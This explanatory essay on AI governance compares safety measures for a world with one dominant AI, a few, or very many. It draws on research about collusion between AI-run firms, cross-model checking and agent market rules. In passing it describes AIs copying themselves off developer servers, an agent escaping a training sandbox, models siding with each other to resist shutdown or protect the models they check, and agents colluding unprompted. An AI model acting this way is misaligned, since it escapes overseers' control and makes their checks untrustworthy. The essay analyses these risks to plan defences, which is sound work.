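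Coordination doesn't help if good values are a handicap. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", AIs that want only to expand and consume as fast as possible. A locust might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. An AI that wanted the galaxy for some other purpose couldn't do the same without destroying it, and would have nothing to offer the locust in a bargain. Stopping locusts might take strict central control, which has its own dangers.

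A commenter on the talk doubts that locusts would win much, because they think there is about an 80 percent chance that defence has the advantage in space, in which case other factions could keep what they had settled. But Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, argues that an AI that defers to people could lose to one that does not, because people make mistakes and may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it.

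### War and the single dangerous faction

Because wars between AIs could also kill bystanders, a population of factions is safer than a single AI only if:

chance that enough factions are aligned × (1 − chance of a ruinous war) > chance that a single AI is aligned

If ten independent factions each have a 10 percent chance of being aligned and people need only one aligned faction, ten factions are safer than a single AI unless the chance of ruinous war is above 85 percent. But if each faction has a 60 percent chance and people need half of them to be aligned, a 28 percent chance of war is enough to make the single AI safer. As each AI becomes more reliable, people gain less from spreading the risk, and a smaller chance of war cancels the gain.

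The risk of war also adds up over time. At 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one war passes 28 percent after about 33 years and reaches 63 percent within a century. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if lasting conflict is likely enough, people may be better off taking a single gamble.

Trying to avoid war by creating a single ruler could start a war. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* (2025), an essay from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on decentralised AI, notes that several countries already have weapons that could destroy civilisation. If they believe one AI project is about to take over the world, they may attack first.

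Having more factions makes it more likely that at least one will be friendly to people, but also that at least one will be hostile. Where attack is much easier than defence, one hostile faction may be enough for a catastrophe. If each faction has an independent 1 percent chance of being willing and able to release an engineered pandemic, the chance that at least one is willing and able is about 10 percent with ten factions and 63 percent with a hundred.

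If defence is about as strong as attack, most factions can contain a hostile one, much as societies contain violent criminals. The balance may differ between technologies. A world with many AIs might be able to repair software quickly but still have no good protection against a new biological virus.

### Abuse by people

An AI that does what its operators want can still be dangerous if it leaves a few of them in charge of everyone else. Power is already unequal, but 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 percent. Rulers also depend on soldiers, officials and workers who may refuse to cooperate, but a ruler with enough AI agents might not need them.

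Qureshi interviewed Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, who doubts that existing checks and balances would prevent this. These checks developed over centuries to restrain people working at human speed, and a small group with a large, fast AI workforce might get around them. Hadshar thinks this could happen without a coup.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives further reasons to fear a single centre of power. It would attract ruthless people, who are often good at getting to the top. Whoever gained control could lock in their values for everyone else, and an attacker would need to capture only one organisation. One organisation would also probably do less testing than a whole industry, so a deceptive AI could fool it more easily.

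Having several AI factions protects against these dangers only if different people control the factions. Five unrelated models that all obeyed one government would do little to restrain it.

### How many people should hold power

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) estimates that about 10,000 to 1,000,000 people should hold power if the aim is to make the long-term future as good as possible. This assumes that they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. The estimate covers people who shape the future, not AIs.

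The main model has three types of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" want to use distant galaxies for the best purpose, and the model assumes they are right about what that is. "Rivals" want the same galaxies for something incompatible. "Easygoers" are satisfied with a good life nearer home and sell their claims to the rest cheaply. If B bodhisattvas and R rivals have equal resources, the share of possible value that the future achieves is:

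B ÷ (B + R)

Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. A small group will probably contain neither, in which case the future has almost no value in the model. Each additional powerholder is another chance to include a bodhisattva, until the group is large enough to contain both types.

| Powerholders | Chance of at least one bodhisattva or rival | Expected share of possible value |
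|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 43% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 50% |

Where the plateau falls depends on how rare bodhisattvas are, and Forethought's guesses range from one person in four to one in a million.

Another model concerns moral public goods, which Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) defines as things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. If each person values a dollar spent on such a good a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on private aims, a deal in which everyone contributes benefits the contributors only if there are at least 1,000 of them. Forethought thinks the fraction could be as low as a millionth, so adding people could keep helping until there are about a million.

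Powerholders might also improve one another's values. A lone dictator may hear only from flatterers, while equals can disagree with one another. Forethought expects most of the benefit of this disagreement to come from the first 10 to 100 people. Larger groups, up to about 10,000 people, are also more likely to include someone who will investigate unusual moral ideas that the others would come to accept.

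But a larger group is also more likely to include a "destroyer", a person who could ruin everything alone. If one person in a million is a destroyer, a group of a million has a 63 percent chance of including at least one. The best number is about 10,000 when destroyers are added to the main model. Forethought considers it rather unlikely that one person could do so much damage, and gives this model less weight.

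The estimate depends heavily on such guesses. It assumes that value rises in proportion to resources, and that powerholders can trade and make agreements on a huge scale. It leaves out fairness and the likelihood that people who seize power are worse than average. Mainly for these reasons, Forethought's best guess for the ideal number is higher than the range its models produce. Real powerholders would also be more alike than random strangers, especially if they were colleagues who had carried out a coup together.

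The figure therefore applies to powerholders, not to AI factions. A single AI could serve 10,000 powerholders if it faithfully carried out the decisions of a large assembly, while ten AIs that each obeyed a different owner would serve only ten. Similarly, if a million copies of a model shared one set of values, they would not provide a million separate chances of finding a bodhisattva.

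## What safety plans should assume

Developers and governments have to choose safety measures before anyone knows whether one faction, a handful or very many will hold AI power. Tomašev and colleagues point out that most work on AI safety has assumed a single powerful system, which its developer can test and correct before release. Testing and correcting one system does less to protect against dangers from a rival's model or from thousands of agents working together.

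### If one AI will dominate

A developer whose AI will dominate has to give it the right goals, stop anyone from stealing its weights and limit who can command it.

Checking a model's goals takes time, and mistakes matter most when the model is about to help build its successor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei's company, Anthropic, has started with 14 days. Evaluators could use the time to search for hidden goals. But a 90-day wait would use up almost all of a developer's three-month lead, unless the law made rivals wait too.

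Anyone who steals a model's weights can run as many copies as their chips allow and can train away the goals the developer gave it. The model might also try to copy itself to outside computers, so security has to stop the developer's own AI agents as well as foreign spies.

To prevent abuse by people, a developer can require several officeholders to approve any major use of the model. Suppose three of five keyholders must agree, and each keyholder has an independent 10 percent chance of being willing to abuse the model. The chance that at least three are willing is 0.9 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single keyholder. Most of this protection disappears if one person chooses all five keyholders.

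A plan that only makes one developer's model safe and guards its weights is dangerous if several factions turn out to be strong. A rival's model could still be unsafe, and an attacker could download a different model.

### If a handful of developers will share power

Outsiders can inspect every powerful developer if there are only a few. Anthropic has given staff from METR, an evaluation group, access much like that of its own employees. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

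Good access for evaluators doesn't guarantee that the public learns much. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what it had left out. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. This problem is hard to avoid in an oligopoly because details that would reassure a rival could also help it catch up.

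Developers could also agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for such limits, though it defends competition as a protection against concentrated power. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before crossing each limit. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing.

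OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which follows directly from pretraining loss. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered to collaborate but objected that loss doesn't measure much of what makes a model capable. A limit on loss would also be easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, so such a limit would not have restricted the capability gain from one to the other, which is roughly nine months of progress at 29 points a year.

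Constantin adds that OpenAI's proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a developer that broke it. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is similarly vague. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits.

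OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab used about 16 percent of the world's operating AI compute, almost as much as the 18 percent used by OpenAI and Anthropic.

Without an agreement, a developer that holds back may lose its position to rivals. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, and said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures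 Project (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

Amodei thinks one company's example can still influence others, because job candidates tell the companies they turn down that they preferred Anthropic's safety practices, and those companies then take an interest in those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but thinks that Anthropic's standards are too low and that its attempt to lead makes everyone hurry towards superintelligence. Amodei also wants laws that require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, the speed limit and a slower pace at the frontier.

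Developers can also use one another's models as checkers. Suppose 10 percent of a model's work contains a flaw, and a checker from another developer misses 10 percent of flaws. If flaws and misses are unrelated, 1 percent of the work gets through with a flaw. If half of the flaws are ones that neither model can detect, and the checker misses 10 percent of the rest, 5.5 percent of the work gets through with a flaw.

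The checker should also make its judgement before it sees anyone else's. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave groups of four agents 5,760 invented loan applications. When agents running on a small model decided in turn, approval rates ranged from 67 percent to over 95 percent depending only on their order. Agents running on larger models agreed over 99.9 percent of the time and almost never corrected an earlier mistake. Letting agents decide separately removed the effect of order. But when a small model then combined their decisions, it approved about 98 percent of applications, including 95 percent of those from applicants with poor credit. All four agents in a group ran on the same model, so agents running on models from several developers might disagree more.

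Plans for an oligopoly fail if models from different developers side with one another, for instance to resist being shut down. Auditors would then count several factions where there was only one, and models assigned to check others might protect them instead. If one developer pulls far ahead, it may no longer need to keep its agreements. If open-weight models stay only three to seven months behind the leading models, limits that hold the leaders back for a year may let models outside the agreement catch up.

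### If power is spread among very many

If there are thousands of factions, nobody can inspect or bargain with each one, and some will probably be hostile. People would then need rules for how agents deal with one another, and defences that work even when some agents break those rules.

Tomašev and colleagues consider a network in which no single agent is very capable. To analyse a company's finances, one agent finds the filings, another extracts the figures, a third looks for trends and a fourth assigns the work and combines the results. A large enough network might be able to do everything a person can, even if every agent in it had passed its own safety test. The researchers call this a "patchwork AGI", and warn that people might not notice when it arrived. They propose four layers of protection:

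- market design, meaning rules for what agents may reach, buy and sell;
- baseline agent safety, including tests before entry and a reliable way to stop each agent;
- monitoring by people and software that look for dangerous groups of agents;
- regulation, including liability, insurance and taxes on excessive accumulation of compute.

The market's connections to the internet, banks and infrastructure would be guarded. Each agent would have an unforgeable digital identity linked to its legal owner, as would any agents it created. Before a risky job, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found it had acted maliciously or carelessly. Circuit breakers would slow or halt activity if, for example, one group of agents suddenly took over a large share of the compute.

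Several layers of defense help most if they fail for different reasons. If each of four layers independently stops 80 percent of attacks, only 0.16 percent get through all of them. If there is also a 10 percent chance that one shared flaw disables every layer, about 10 percent get through on average. Running all the monitors on the same model could create such a flaw.

Liability gives owners a reason to follow the rules. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every regulation. It is harder to decide who should pay when hundreds of agents each contributed a little to the harm. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating the group of agents as the law treats a corporation, an idea close to the A-corp.

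Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, build on this proposal. They argue that agents can drift into collusion even if each is aligned when tested alone. Their remedy is a "governance graph", a public set of rules for what each agent may do, what evidence counts against it and what penalties follow. An agent that only wants profit should obey if:

chance of detection × penalty ≥ profit from breaking the rule

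If collusion earns $300 and the chance of detection is 40 percent, the penalty has to be at least $750 to deter it. The same condition applies to agreements between AI developers, but OpenAI's proposal doesn't yet specify who would inspect or what the penalty would be.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title, tested the idea in a simulated market. Two firms run by AI repeatedly decided how much of two products to make, and a product's price fell as its total supply rose. In earlier experiments by Lin and colleagues, language models had learned to divide such a market, each making mostly one product. They did this without being told to collude and without talking to each other.

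The new experiment compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the firms simply pursued profit. In the second, their prompts contained a written ban on collusion. In the third, a program monitored public market data and issued warnings, then fines of 35 to 100 percent of a round's profits, and finally suspensions. Firms that returned to competing could recover good standing. The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4 by how far specialisation and concentration exceeded the competitive level.

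| Rules | Average score | Strong or severe collusion | Severe collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.0 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Enforced penalties | 1.8 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The ban made little difference overall, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it. Enforcement worked in all six combinations of models. Without enforcement, having several developers gave no protection in this case, since firms running on different developers' models colluded about as much (3.2 on average) as firms running on the same model (3.0).

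The result is encouraging but narrow. The program looked for specialisation and concentration, and the researchers used the same two signs to measure success. Some firms may have learned to collude without showing those signs. Total profits fell by 16 percent, but part of that fall came from the fines. The penalties also didn't prevent most violations, since 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or other sanction. A market with hundreds of firms, private messages and real money would be much harder to police.

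Such rules also need central machinery, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people or a patchwork AGI could capture it. The rules do little if all the agents belong to one faction, because the AI overseers might be on the agents' side. In an oligopoly, the rules could miss the most powerful agents, which work inside the companies that develop them and may never enter a public market.

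### Measures that survive a wrong guess

The table rates measures by how much they are likely to help in each population.

| Measure | Unipolar | Oligopolistic | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster software repairs, disease monitoring and other defences | Some | Some | Strong |
| Securing leading models' weights | Strong | Some | Little |
| Waiting before a model helps build its successor | Strong | Strong if all wait | Little |
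| Requiring several people to approve major uses | Strong | Some | Little |
| Embedded evaluators | Some | Strong | Little |
| Limits agreed between developers | Little | Strong | Little |
| Checks by other developers' models | Little | Some | Some |
| Agent identification, bonds and market rules | Little | Some | Strong |
| Merging the leading projects | Some | Harmful | Harmful |
| Releasing leading models' weights | Some | Harmful | Harmful |

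Only defences are useful in all three populations. They protect people from an attack no matter who carries it out, though they may not hold for long against a single dominant AI.

Merging the leading projects could end a dangerous race if one of them was going to win anyway, but in an oligopoly it would remove the rivals that might have restrained the winner. Releasing model weights gives others a chance to resist a dominant developer, but it also arms hostile groups. This makes a diffuse population more dangerous if attack is easier than defence. If defenders benefit more than attackers from the released models, release could make that population safer.

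### A worked example

A planner can estimate how much each measure would reduce the chance of catastrophe in each population, then weight the results:

expected benefit = P(unipolar) × benefit + P(oligopolistic) × benefit + P(diffuse) × benefit

Suppose that without any measures, the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent if one AI faction dominates, 20 percent if a few do and 25 percent if none does. Suppose also that securing model weights would lower those chances by 8, 5 and 1 percentage points respectively. Current trends favour a handful of leading developers, so a planner might give a few dominant factions a 60 percent chance and the other two outcomes 20 percent each. Securing weights would then lower the overall chance of catastrophe by 0.2 × 8 + 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.8 percentage points.

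The first three columns of the table give invented benefits in percentage points. The last three give the expected benefit if the planner assigns a 60 percent probability to the named population and 20 percent to each of the other two.

| Measure | Unipolar | Oligopolistic | Diffuse | 60% unipolar | 60% oligopolistic | 60% diffuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure weights | 8 | 5 | 1 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
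| Agree limits | 1 | 8 | 0 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Identify agents and enforce market rules | 0 | 3 | 8 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| Improve defences | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Merge leading projects | 4 | −6 | −1 | 1.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| Release weights | 3 | −2 | −6 | 0.2 | −1.8 | −3.4 |

Better defences never rank first among the measures, but their expected benefit is at least 3.8 points whichever population is most likely. Agreed limits rank first if an oligopoly is likely and are among the weakest measures otherwise. A planner who can afford several measures should also allow for their costs and overlap, since two measures may prevent the same catastrophe.

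Merging needs to be assessed separately because it changes which population exists. The table uses an assumed 26 percent chance that a merged project causes a catastrophe, whichever population would have formed without the merger. This is lower than the 30 percent for a unipolar population that forms without a merger, but higher than the 20 percent for an oligopoly. If the other two populations are equally likely, merging reduces the risk only when the chance of a unipolar outcome without it is above 47 percent.

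Mergers and weight releases are also very hard to reverse. Developers and governments can tighten a speed limit or change a market rule every year, so they can start with those and wait for better evidence before doing anything permanent.

### Signs that should change the plan

Some of the evidence is already available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures that developers could publish: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers divide their compute. If other developers published the same figures, planners could see whether one developer was pulling ahead of the rest.

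No study has established at what point a plan should change, so the thresholds below are judgements.

| Sign | Latest value | Threshold | Data source | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest developer's share of operating AI compute | about 11%, end of 2025 | 30% | Epoch AI's estimates of chip users | Prepare for one dominant AI |
| Leader's gap over its closest rival | about 0 points, November 2026 | 15 points, or six months | Epoch Capabilities Index, with evaluators checking unreleased models | Prepare for one dominant AI |
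| Leader's research speed compared with its closest rival's | unknown | twice as fast for six months | METR's assessments and developers' own measures | Prepare for one dominant AI |
| How often rivals' models take the same side when their employers conflict | unknown | 75% of tests | New experiments with models working for rival companies | Count them as at most two factions and stop relying on cross-checks |
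| Lag of the best open-weight models | about 3 months, December 2026 | under 1 month for half a year | Epoch AI and Raschka | Put more into defences and market rules |
| Agents' spending without approval | about $120,000 a month at most on x402 | $100 million a month | Blockchain analyses and payment companies | Require identification and bonds |
| Critical systems in which one faction has an immediate access score of 12 or more | unknown | half | Regulators' registers, with permissions added | Reduce permissions and bring in other factions' models |

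Three of the seven latest values are unknown. Two of these concern the chance that a single faction will dominate, either because one developer pulls ahead or because several developers' models act together. Finding these values would be more useful than counting agents again.

Developers might also stay just below a threshold they know about. Tomašev and colleagues recommend keeping the exact triggers for market monitoring secret, as financial auditors do. Governments could publish which signs they watch and let an independent body keep the exact thresholds secret, but this would make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a government had ignored a warning.
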